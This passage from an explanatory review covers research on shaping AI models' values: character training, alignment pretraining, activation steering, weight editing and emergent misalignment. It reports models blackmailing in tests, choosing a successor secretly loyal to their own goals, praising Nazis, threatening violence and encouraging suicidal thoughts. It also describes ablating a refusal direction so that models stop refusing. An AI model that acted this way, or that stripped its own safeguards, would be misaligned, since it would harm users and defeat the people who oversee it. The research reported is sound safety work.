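|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Surprisingly, the table shows that thousands of examples of exactly the right behaviour did little to fix the problem, while a far smaller set of conversations in which the AI was never tempted nearly eliminated it. Three million tokens is roughly two million words, or about 25 novels. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the final rewriting, the AI made harmful choices 19 percent of the time.

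Training on dilemmas that resemble the test can improve a model's behaviour without changing its priorities, much as the camera deterred the shoplifter. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. The advice conversations are better evidence of a change in priorities because the good behaviour appeared in situations the training hadn't covered. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues were testing their own company's models on a limited set of scenarios, and they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

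They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which a fictional AI behaves well and the narrator describes its reasons. Together, the documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The models' knowledge of the constitution improved along with their conduct, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. However, the models, like Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. A model can apparently learn a good deal about its intended character without fully adopting it.

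### Characters made to order

Researchers outside the large companies can also train a model to have a particular character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small, freely available models 11 different characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one. They began by describing each character in about ten first-person sentences. A larger model answered questions with these sentences in its instructions, while the small model answered without them. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the small model to favour the larger model's answers over its own. After this training, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those as well.

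To avoid relying on what the models reported about themselves, Maiya and colleagues had each model choose between two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and act on its choice without revealing it. Another model then judged which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such judgments, they ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. Training the loving character into all three models made their rankings much more alike, raising the correlation from 0.44 to 0.87.

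The characters also persisted when the researchers tried to disrupt them. In one test, the researchers started a conversation with an answer from the untrained model and asked the trained one to continue. They then used a classifier to identify the character from the continuation. The classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect, for models given the full training, and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained without the self-written material.

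Most of the traits on the list describe a manner of speaking, which is closer to personality than to values, and a sarcastic person can still be generous. The loving and malicious characters are more relevant because they concern whether the model helps people or harms them. The same procedure produced both, so the method itself does not favour good values. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little for the loving character but often fell for the malicious one, whose description included giving subtly misleading information.

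A more exact test used attitudes to risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted models that would accept a modest, certain reward over a small chance of a huge one. Their reason was that people could then pay an untrustworthy AI to cooperate, because it would rather have the payment than gamble on a rebellion. They specified how cautious the models should be with a formula for how much the agent values *x* dollars:

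u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

An agent with these preferences values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it chooses the flip over a certain $37 but not over a certain $39. This target is precise enough for the researchers to tell whether training has gone too far, and no one has a comparable target for kindness.

The researchers described the disposition in 8 to 13 statements and put them in the instructions of a frozen copy of each model. The model in training answered 960 open-ended prompts about uncertain decisions without seeing the statements, and the researchers adjusted it until its answers resembled what the copy would have written. They kept multiple-choice gambles with stated odds out of the training to use as a test. Statements about identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than rules for particular situations.

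Success depended heavily on the model. On ordinary multiple-choice gambles, two models from Google's Gemma family behaved almost as if the statements were still in the prompt, while two from Alibaba's Qwen family improved much less. But when the researchers changed the form of the question, for instance by replacing numbers with words like "likely", the best Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for Qwen models trained directly on multiple-choice gambles. For Gemma, direct training worked as well or better. The largest Gemma model also overshot, turning down good bets whenever the decision was close. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which the researchers had not intended.

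In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach a small model compassion for animals, a value that developers had mostly neglected. They trained it on about 3,000 invented reports and policy papers in which institutions take animal welfare into account and do well as a result. The model then scored 77 percent on a test of 26 dilemmas about animals, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many tokens of relevant text. Their advantage also disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The reports presented kindness as good for efficiency and innovation, which might persuade an executive who doesn't care about animals. The higher score may therefore partly reflect a belief that compassion has practical benefits.

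### Starting earlier

All these projects changed a model that had already been trained on a large part of the internet. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead changed the initial training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, and for some of them added stories, articles and textbook passages about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations. These additions made up about 1 percent of the training data.

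The researchers then asked the models, as AI assistants, to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model could make a successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Models trained without the added documents chose the bad option 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for models trained with them. The researchers had written thousands of documents for each of these scenarios, so a separate set of questions for which they wrote none is a better guide. On those questions, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Removing almost all discussion of AI from the training text instead only lowered the rate to 22 percent. Most of the benefit remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

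These shifts are large, but a multiple-choice question about how an AI assistant would act partly tests what the model has learned about AI assistants in general. A model trained on many stories about trustworthy AIs would predict a trustworthy answer even if it behaved differently on real tasks.

Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour. A developer can use the method without starting again, because adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Neither option has a human equivalent, since nobody can change one percent of what a vindictive man read as a child, or raise him from birth four times to compare the effects of different books.

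### What access to the weights amounts to

Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* calls neural networks "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". Nobody can observe most of what happens in a living brain, while developers can read and overwrite everything in a network. Belrose had already argued that this makes gradient descent almost impossible to trick. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, the plan would be part of the computation but would do nothing to improve the AI's answers, so gradient descent would tend to dismantle it and put those weights to better use.

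In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Nate Soares (2023), who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that having the weights is very different from understanding them. He also thought that an AI could easily work out what people want without caring about it. Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay's term "white box", which referred to a method of optimisation that works even if the person using it has no idea how the network functions. Pope also expected human values to be easy for a network to adopt as a basis for its decisions, so that an AI would acquire them well before it could destroy civilisation.

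Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns as brains do, suggested dropping the terms "black box" and "white box". In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that developers can read every weight of a network and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do to a mouse, let alone a person. But he argues that if a model reliably writes "apple" where one might expect "banana", finding a satisfying explanation could take decades, whereas the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch to the left can usually say why fairly quickly. In an earlier online exchange, Belrose had told Byrnes that running an optimiser on a network costs almost nothing and is sufficient for good-enough alignment, with interpretability as a bonus. Byrnes replied that one could fairly call a network a black box with an extra output that supplies the gradient, but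 he disagreed that having the gradient was enough to make advanced AI safe.

The recent experiments support part of each position. Dhoot and colleagues changed how their models handled risk without knowing which weights were responsible, much as Pope and Belrose would expect. But the models they trained directly on multiple-choice gambles often failed when they were not given choices. When asked to divide a budget freely, these models tended to answer in the format of their training and stake everything on the gamble. Their training loss had fallen because they had learned to answer one type of question. The gradient did not reveal this, and the researchers discovered it by testing the models.

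Testing can therefore make up for a lack of understanding, as long as the tests cover the situations that matter. Soares worries more that tests can't cover the most important situation, in which an AI really could overpower the people in charge of it. A simulation of it may not convince the AI, and a failure in the real situation might be impossible to correct.

Byrnes and Belrose also disagree about what human upbringing shows. Belrose finds it striking how well rewards, punishments and role models work, and regards the brain's innate reward system as a crude white-box method, since it acts directly on the brain's circuits and reliably produces empathy, parental feeling and a desire for revenge. On this view, a developer's training signal corresponds to the reward system. Byrnes credits evolution with most of the decency of adults, and compares praising parents for it to praising them for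 their children's four-chambered hearts. Byrnes adds that a reward model imitates adults' opinions, which are very different from the drives those adults were born with. If Byrnes is right, we can learn little from the ordinary success of child-rearing about how to reform someone whose drives are unusual.

Their most important disagreement for brain emulation is over how far the argument extends. Byrnes thinks it may apply to language models but not to an AI that learns the way a brain does. A person can lie in bed, think something through and get up with changed beliefs, so controlling what such a mind sees and hears gives only limited control over it. A person can also keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, which suggests that the brain's learning is much less precise than gradient descent. And since a brain never stops learning, by the time an experiment on it produces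 results, the mind has already changed a little.

Belrose denied that the argument depends on language models, writing that it should hold for almost any AI that developers shape with white-box optimisation and not just with rewards, threats or clever prompts. Developers could let a constantly learning AI train in many environments and observe the effects. Such learning is less stable, but the instability should harm the AI's abilities as well as its values, so developers would probably notice. Belrose also saw no reason to expect the human reward system to erase secret desires.

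The testing suggestion is reasonable for changes that show up within days. Byrnes was more concerned with an AI that spends years learning an unfamiliar job, as a company founder does, and no standard set of trials could anticipate everything it would learn. The same would largely be true of an emulated person. Belrose's condition could also be hard to meet, because it requires an optimiser that can act on the mind's connections, and a simulated brain may not supply a usable gradient.

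## Steering and editing a network from the inside

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without computing a gradient. In steering, they record the network's internal activity, work out which pattern goes with a trait, and add or subtract that pattern while the model writes. In weight editing, they decide which weights to change and overwrite them. Both methods require some knowledge of what goes on inside the network, which fine-tuning does not.

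### Finding a direction and pushing along it

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its results to the list before passing it on. To find the direction for a trait, researchers get the model to write some answers that show the trait and some that don't, usually by instructing it to behave one way or the other. They average the lists for each set of answers and subtract:

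v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

To steer the model, they add a multiple of v at one or more layers each time it produces a token:

h becomes h + αv

Here h is the model's current activity and α is the strength of the push. A negative α suppresses the trait.

Suppose the list had only two numbers and the trait was greed. When the model answers questions about a neighbour's lost wallet, its activity averages (6, 3) for greedy answers and (2, 2) for honest ones, so v is (4, 1). On a new question its activity happens to be (2, 3):

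| α | Activity after steering |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0, 2.5) |
| 0 | (2, 3) |
| 0.5 | (4, 3.5) |
| 1 | (6, 4) |
| 10 | (42, 13) |

With α at 1, the activity is close to what it was for greedy answers. With α at 10, it is far from anything the later layers received in training, so they will probably produce nonsense. Even a small α can cause trouble if the second number also helps determine whether the model refuses dangerous requests, because a push against greed will then change its refusals too.

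Real models respond to α in roughly this way. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that weak pushes did little, strong ones produced repetition or gibberish, and the useful strength varied between directions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, pushed three models away from their usual assistant character. One claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo under a moderate push, and two turned to mystical, theatrical prose under an extreme one. The same push can also work well on some prompts and badly on others, as *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work.

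### Anthropic's persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, automated the search for such directions and called the results persona vectors. Their system needed only a trait's name and a short description to start. One language model wrote the contrasting instructions and the test questions, and another scored the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination (making things up) in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

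The vectors tracked the effects of fine-tuning well. Chen and colleagues trained the models on many datasets, some written to bring out one of the traits and others containing mistakes in medicine, mathematics or code. The distance a model's activity moved along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the model then showed that trait, at between 0.76 and 0.97. It also correlated with the other traits, at between 0.34 and 0.86, so the vectors were not cleanly separate. The researchers could also make useful predictions before training, by measuring how much further the training answers lay along a vector than the answers the model would have written itself. Prison governors have no comparable way to predict how a new programme will affect inmates.

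Removing a trait was harder, because subtracting its vector after training suppressed the trait but could damage the model's general knowledge. Preventative steering, which adds the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, did less damage. If the added vector already makes the model hallucinate, for example, fine-tuning puts little pressure on the weights to produce the same effect. Most of the hallucination should then stop when the vector is removed.

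Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared steering during and after training by teaching a model 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Learning unfamiliar facts tends to make a model hallucinate more, meaning that it states things it doesn't know. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 percent but also increased hallucination. Steering after training brought hallucination back to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 percent. Steering during training kept hallucination at its original level with 79 percent accuracy. It also left scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, almost unchanged.

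Steering can disturb more than general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, with and without preventative steering. They then checked how often the models complied with the harmful requests in the HarmBench test.

| Model | Harmful compliance, hallucination data | Hallucination score after steering | Harmful compliance, sycophancy data |
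|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 22% | 95 | 8% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 4% | 77 | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% → 6% | 70 | 48% → 48% |

The arrows run from no steering to the strongest steering. Steering against hallucination changed compliance with harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination, and it barely affected MMLU scores. This is partly because the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, which steering may have prevented. The effect on compliance was unintended but mostly welcome, though with the sycophancy data the safety tests gave conflicting results about whether each model had become safer. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

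### Which traits steering can reach

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits, rather than three, on two other open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if steering brought it out, and intractable if neither was true.

Exaggeration, rudeness, flattery and invention were among the easiest traits to bring out. Patience, gentleness and ethical conduct barely moved, partly because both models already showed them and a trait that starts at 90 out of 100 has little room to rise. The study is therefore more useful for making a good model worse than for repairing a bad one, which would usually require negative pushes that Zeng and colleagues did not systematically try.

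They also steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, and both appeared in 64 of 171 pairs. In 40 pairs, steering towards each trait interfered with the other, and in all 40 the model showed neither trait strongly by default. This is a problem for anyone hoping to build a character by combining traits, since the traits a model doesn't already show strongly are the ones that most need adding.

These directions form very early in training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors from saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its state at many points in training. Usable vectors for traits such as evil appeared within the first 0.22 percent of the initial training on text, while humour took much longer. The early vectors could steer the finished assistant, though their direction differed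 noticeably from that of the later ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training mainly strengthens or weakens existing personas, and that most of the weakening happens in the stage where the model learns from comparisons of answers.

A well-behaved assistant still contains a direction for evil, and developers have only made the model less likely to follow it. Zeng and colleagues would normally have computed a vector from the model's evil answers, but gpt-oss-20b refuses to write them. They instead took a vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding it to the original model raised its evil score to an average of about 62 out of 100.

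To study the assistant character, Lu and colleagues had each of three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They found that the resulting patterns of activity differed mainly in how close each role was to the ordinary assistant. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and editing, but drifted away when users talked about their emotional troubles or pressed the models about their own nature. In one such conversation with a simulated user, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

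A constant push towards the assistant would affect every answer, so Lu and colleagues used one that acts only when it is needed:

h becomes h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v points towards the assistant and has length 1, h·v measures how far the current activity lies in that direction, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5, the formula raises a value of 3 to 5 and leaves a value of 6 unchanged. On prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character, this method cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in two models, without lowering their scores in mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions or emotional intelligence. The researchers picked the best of many settings using these same tests, so results elsewhere may be somewhat worse.

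### Overwriting a stored fact

Steering leaves the weights alone. The best-known method for editing them comes from Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, who in 2022 made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They treated one of the network's weight matrices, W, as a kind of lookup table. The pattern of activity for "Eiffel Tower" is a key, k, and multiplying it by W produces an output, Wk, that leads the model to say "Paris". If r is an output that would lead it to say "Rome", the simplest edit is:

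W becomes W + (r − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The second term is the gap between the wanted and the actual output, multiplied by the key written as a row (kᵀ) and divided by the key's squared length. Mathematicians call this a rank-one update because the whole change is a single column times a single row. Suppose k is (1, 0), the present output is (3, 1) and the wanted output is (1, 4). The gap is (−2, 3), and after the edit the key produces exactly (1, 4). A key at right angles to it, (0, 1), gives the same output as before. But if the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8), it overlaps with the tower's, and the edit also shifts the Louvre's output toward Rome by 0.6 of the gap, or (−1.2, 1.8). Meng and colleagues reduced such damage by adjusting the formula to account for the keys that occur most often in ordinary text.

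"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used a method called causal tracing to choose where to edit a fact. The researchers scrambled the model's representation of the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity one place at a time to see where that brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers, and editing there worked, which seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

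*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) showed that a successful edit does not confirm that tracing had found where the fact was stored. Edits worked just as well in layers where tracing suggested the facts were not stored. The tracing results gave no insight into which layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another. This suggests that learning where a network holds something and learning how to change it can be separate problems.

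Later work found more problems with fact editing. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models also updated the facts that follow from the new one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in a city in another country should also name that country when asked where the tower is. Editing methods often failed at this, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In 2024 Wanli Yang and colleagues found that a single edit could occasionally wreck a model's general performance, though other researchers traced much of that problem to a flaw in how the software computed the edit.

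Besides facts such as the location of a tower, researchers have edited behaviors that are closer to values. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found in each a pattern of internal activity, called a direction, that appeared when the model refused a harmful request. They altered the weights so that the models could no longer produce activity along that direction. The models mostly stopped refusing and kept nearly all their other abilities. In 2025 Baixiang Huang and colleagues used editing methods to change models' choices in moral scenarios, and reported that some edits also changed choices in scenarios they had not edited.

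The refusal edit is precise and lasting, but it changes only one kind of behavior. A model that can no longer refuse a request may still represent it as harmful. The moral edits are more plausibly changes of values because they generalize to new cases. However, they were tested on written scenarios about what an agent should do, and a model can learn to answer such questions differently without acting differently in real tasks. Nobody seems to have shown that an edit can reorder a model's priorities across many kinds of task without disturbing much else.

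### How well researchers can read a network

A developer who understood how a network makes its decisions could presumably edit them more reliably. Until recently, most researchers believed that single neurons, the small units inside each layer, were the wrong thing to study. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts have to share neurons. To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a much longer list of features, with only a few active at a time.

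Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew in 2025. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. In December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from fully reverse-engineering networks to problems where it could measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), its leader, Neel Nanda, gave the example of Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, in which plain steering had worked better than more complex methods.

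Two papers from 2026 have since revived the case for single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity about as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence. Neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have often started with one thing and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, but calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on what counts as one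 job.

Two sets of experiments in November support much of this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of only what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact. This may help explain the result of Hase and colleagues,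 because if a model can reach "Paris" by several routes, an edit does not have to be made in one particular place.

Readable neurons are already somewhat useful for intervening in a network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered models with the output of chosen neurons about as well as with directions found by training. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

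According to a Newsroom America article (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be nearly right. Someone who knows every word in a language may still be unable to follow a legal contract. Similarly, researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still be far from understanding how millions of them together determine whether a model will deceive its user.

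*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from seeking a complete account of neural networks and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as tracing the causes of bad behaviour and catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words.

### Does steering change what a model values?

When a developer stops steering, the model returns to exactly what it was before, as a mouse does when the light controlling its neurons is switched off. This reversibility matters less than it seems to, because anyone can make the change permanent in a few seconds by adding the same vector to one layer's fixed offsets, which are ordinary weights. The effect is the same as adding the vector at every step. It is harder to determine whether the model's priorities are different during steering.

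There is some evidence that steering can change a model's values. A persona vector changes answers to questions that played no part in finding it, whereas a shop camera changes how people behave only in the shop. The vector probably works by changing which kind of character the model is writing, since these vectors form long before the model becomes an assistant with a character of its own. In a human actor, a change of character would count against a change of values, because the actor has values apart from the role. It is much less clear that a language model does. If its values are those of the character it reliably plays, then permanently changing that character would change its values.

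Some results suggest that steering can leave a model's other priorities in place. When Zeng and colleagues added the evil vector to gpt-oss-20b, the model sometimes began reasoning towards a harmful answer, noted that this broke its policies, and refused. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, broke off to say it had made a mistake, and gave a mostly sensible explanation, even though the steering was still on. It recovered in this way in 3.8 percent of its answers, while four smaller models did so in under 1 percent of theirs. An instruction to get back on track raised the Llama 3.3 70B rate to 14.8 percent.

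These recoveries resemble the case of the bookkeeper on the Parkinson's drug, who gambles at night and is ashamed of it. Steering, like the drug, creates an urge, and something else in the system still opposes acting on it. But the recoveries are too rare to show that steering usually works this way. A model that reads its own off-topic text may also correct it simply because corrections usually follow such text. McKenzie and colleagues found that this explained much of the effect but not all.

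A better test would borrow from research on people. If adding a steering vector had made a model give more weight to honesty, the model should give up something it otherwise pursues, such as a passing score on a coding task, to avoid misleading anyone. It should do so even in kinds of tasks that the researchers didn't use to find the vector, and it should give correspondingly less weight to competing goals. Scores for how honest an answer sounds can't establish any of this.

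Preventative steering has a lasting effect only because it is applied during training, so gradient descent produces different weights. The cap that Lu and colleagues designed limits activations while the model runs but leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect ends when it is removed. Similarly, a friend who grabs a thief's arm whenever he reaches for a jacket prevents the theft only while the friend is present.

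## How deep and how lasting the changes in a network are

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects last after training ends. But it may change only how the model usually behaves, as a shop assistant can learn to be polite to customers he despises. If a model has really acquired a value, it should be hard to make the model act against it, and the value should also affect what the model does in situations unlike the training examples.

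### The argument from jailbreaks

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how anyone could get human values into a machine before it became too capable to correct. He called this the value-loading problem. At the time, programmers did not know how to define even happiness in code. In 2025 the AI researcher JD Pressman wrote that language models had basically solved the problem, because developers can now put a good representation of human judgement into a machine and have the machine act on it.

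A critic replied with an argument from jailbreaks:

1. With the right text, a user can make any language model abandon the conduct its developers trained into it.
2. If text alone can do this to a system, the system has not internalised the values behind that conduct.
3. So language models have not internalised human values.
4. Loading values into a machine means getting the machine to internalise them, so nobody has solved the problem.

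The critic accepts that models behave decently by default, but calls this only a weak preference for human values.

Pressman conceded that "solved" was probably an overstatement and that "generalize" would have been a better word than "internalize". Pressman meant that a machine can now describe human values well enough to use the description, which nobody had known how to achieve before. Pressman also thinks a language model is more like one part of a mind than a whole one. If someone could strip a person down to the part that completes patterns and then prompt it, it would probably say nasty things too. In a complete person, other parts notice that a conversation is going wrong and stop it. Pressman expects jailbreaks to become rare as developers add such parts and take the problem more seriously.

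The argument's weakest step is the claim that words alone can't make someone act against a value they have internalised. Words alone could make many people do so. In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that 26 of 40 men had kept giving a stranger apparent electric shocks, up to 450 volts, because an experimenter told them to continue. The shocks were fake, and some of the men may have suspected this, but many sweated and trembled, so at least some of them probably cared about not hurting people.

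A lie can also lead people to act on their values in ways that defeat the purpose of those values. A grandmother acts out of love for her grandson when she sends her savings to a fraudster posing as him. Some jailbreaks similarly present a harmful request as fiction or safety research.

A successful jailbreak is better evidence that a value is weak than that it is missing. The less work the jailbreak takes and the more often it succeeds, the weaker the value is. Models are at a disadvantage because they don't remember an attacker's earlier attempts, but anyone who relies on a model's values still has to take that into account.

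### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could change its behavior in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws, which the users had not asked for and the answers did not mention. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

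The researchers also trained one comparison model to answer the same requests with secure code, and another to write the same flawed code for users who asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. This suggests that the flawed code caused broad misalignment because it implied that its author was sabotaging people who trusted him.

The misaligned model still gave acceptable answers most of the time. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models consistently did, and both had more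 than 200 billion weights. One was DeepSeek-V3.1, which they asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life.

Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the insecure coding skill by the eighth of 40 updates, before its other answers had become measurably worse. In five of the seven runs that led to misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. This helps developers who test for misalignment, but a developer who is teaching a model to code may not think to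 test its answers on unrelated subjects such as betrayal.

### The villain already in the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with other kinds of bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. One model, trained to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

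Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The scores used in reinforcement learning contain far too little information to teach a model how a villain talks, so the researchers suspect that training drew on something the model had already learned.

Researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity into 2.1 million features, then tested the 1,000 most promising by steering. The strongest feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced bad behaviour, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed most of their bad behaviour. Some of the retrained o3-mini models also referred to a "bad boy"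 persona in their reasoning.

A model trained on a lot of fiction can already portray a character who would sabotage a customer. When the model is trained to write bad code, strengthening that character is an easy way for gradient descent to make the code more likely. The character also has opinions about other things, so training on code could affect everything else the model does.

Work on other models supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent by steering with single features. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that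 a model's internal activity on a question before the bad training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Like the persona vectors described earlier, these results suggest that fine-tuning often selects a character instead of building one.

Emergent misalignment is good evidence that training can change more than habits. Training on a few thousand examples changed how a model treated people, facts and power in situations the examples didn't cover.

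A model trained to write insecure code also sometimes praised Nazis, which is evidence that developers can't easily control how training changes a model's character. Gradient updates make the training answers more likely, but many different characters could have written those answers. If a developer trains a model to return a cashier's extra change, the model may become more honest or more timid, since either trait would fit the examples.

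The change is also less complete than a change of values in a person. Someone who had become a Nazi would not give Nazi answers to 6 percent of questions and kind, sensible answers to the rest, as the network did. Bad training seems to have made the network more likely to answer as a villain, while leaving it to answer the other questions as the ordinary assistant.

### How 120 good examples reversed it

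Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples, a fiftieth of the number that had made it misaligned, cut its misalignment score from about 15 percent to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead cut it to 0.5 percent. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that in three smaller open models, too, most kinds of good data removed most of the misalignment, whatever kind of bad data had caused it.

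The model repaired with health advice mostly stopped acting like a villain, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than the model repaired with secure code.

Ordinary tests can also miss what remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o models the same questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the bad training data.

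| Training | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code only, then 10,000 good conversations | close to 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing good examples with the bad ones hid the problem almost completely from the standard test. Training on good examples afterwards worked far better, though a trace remained.

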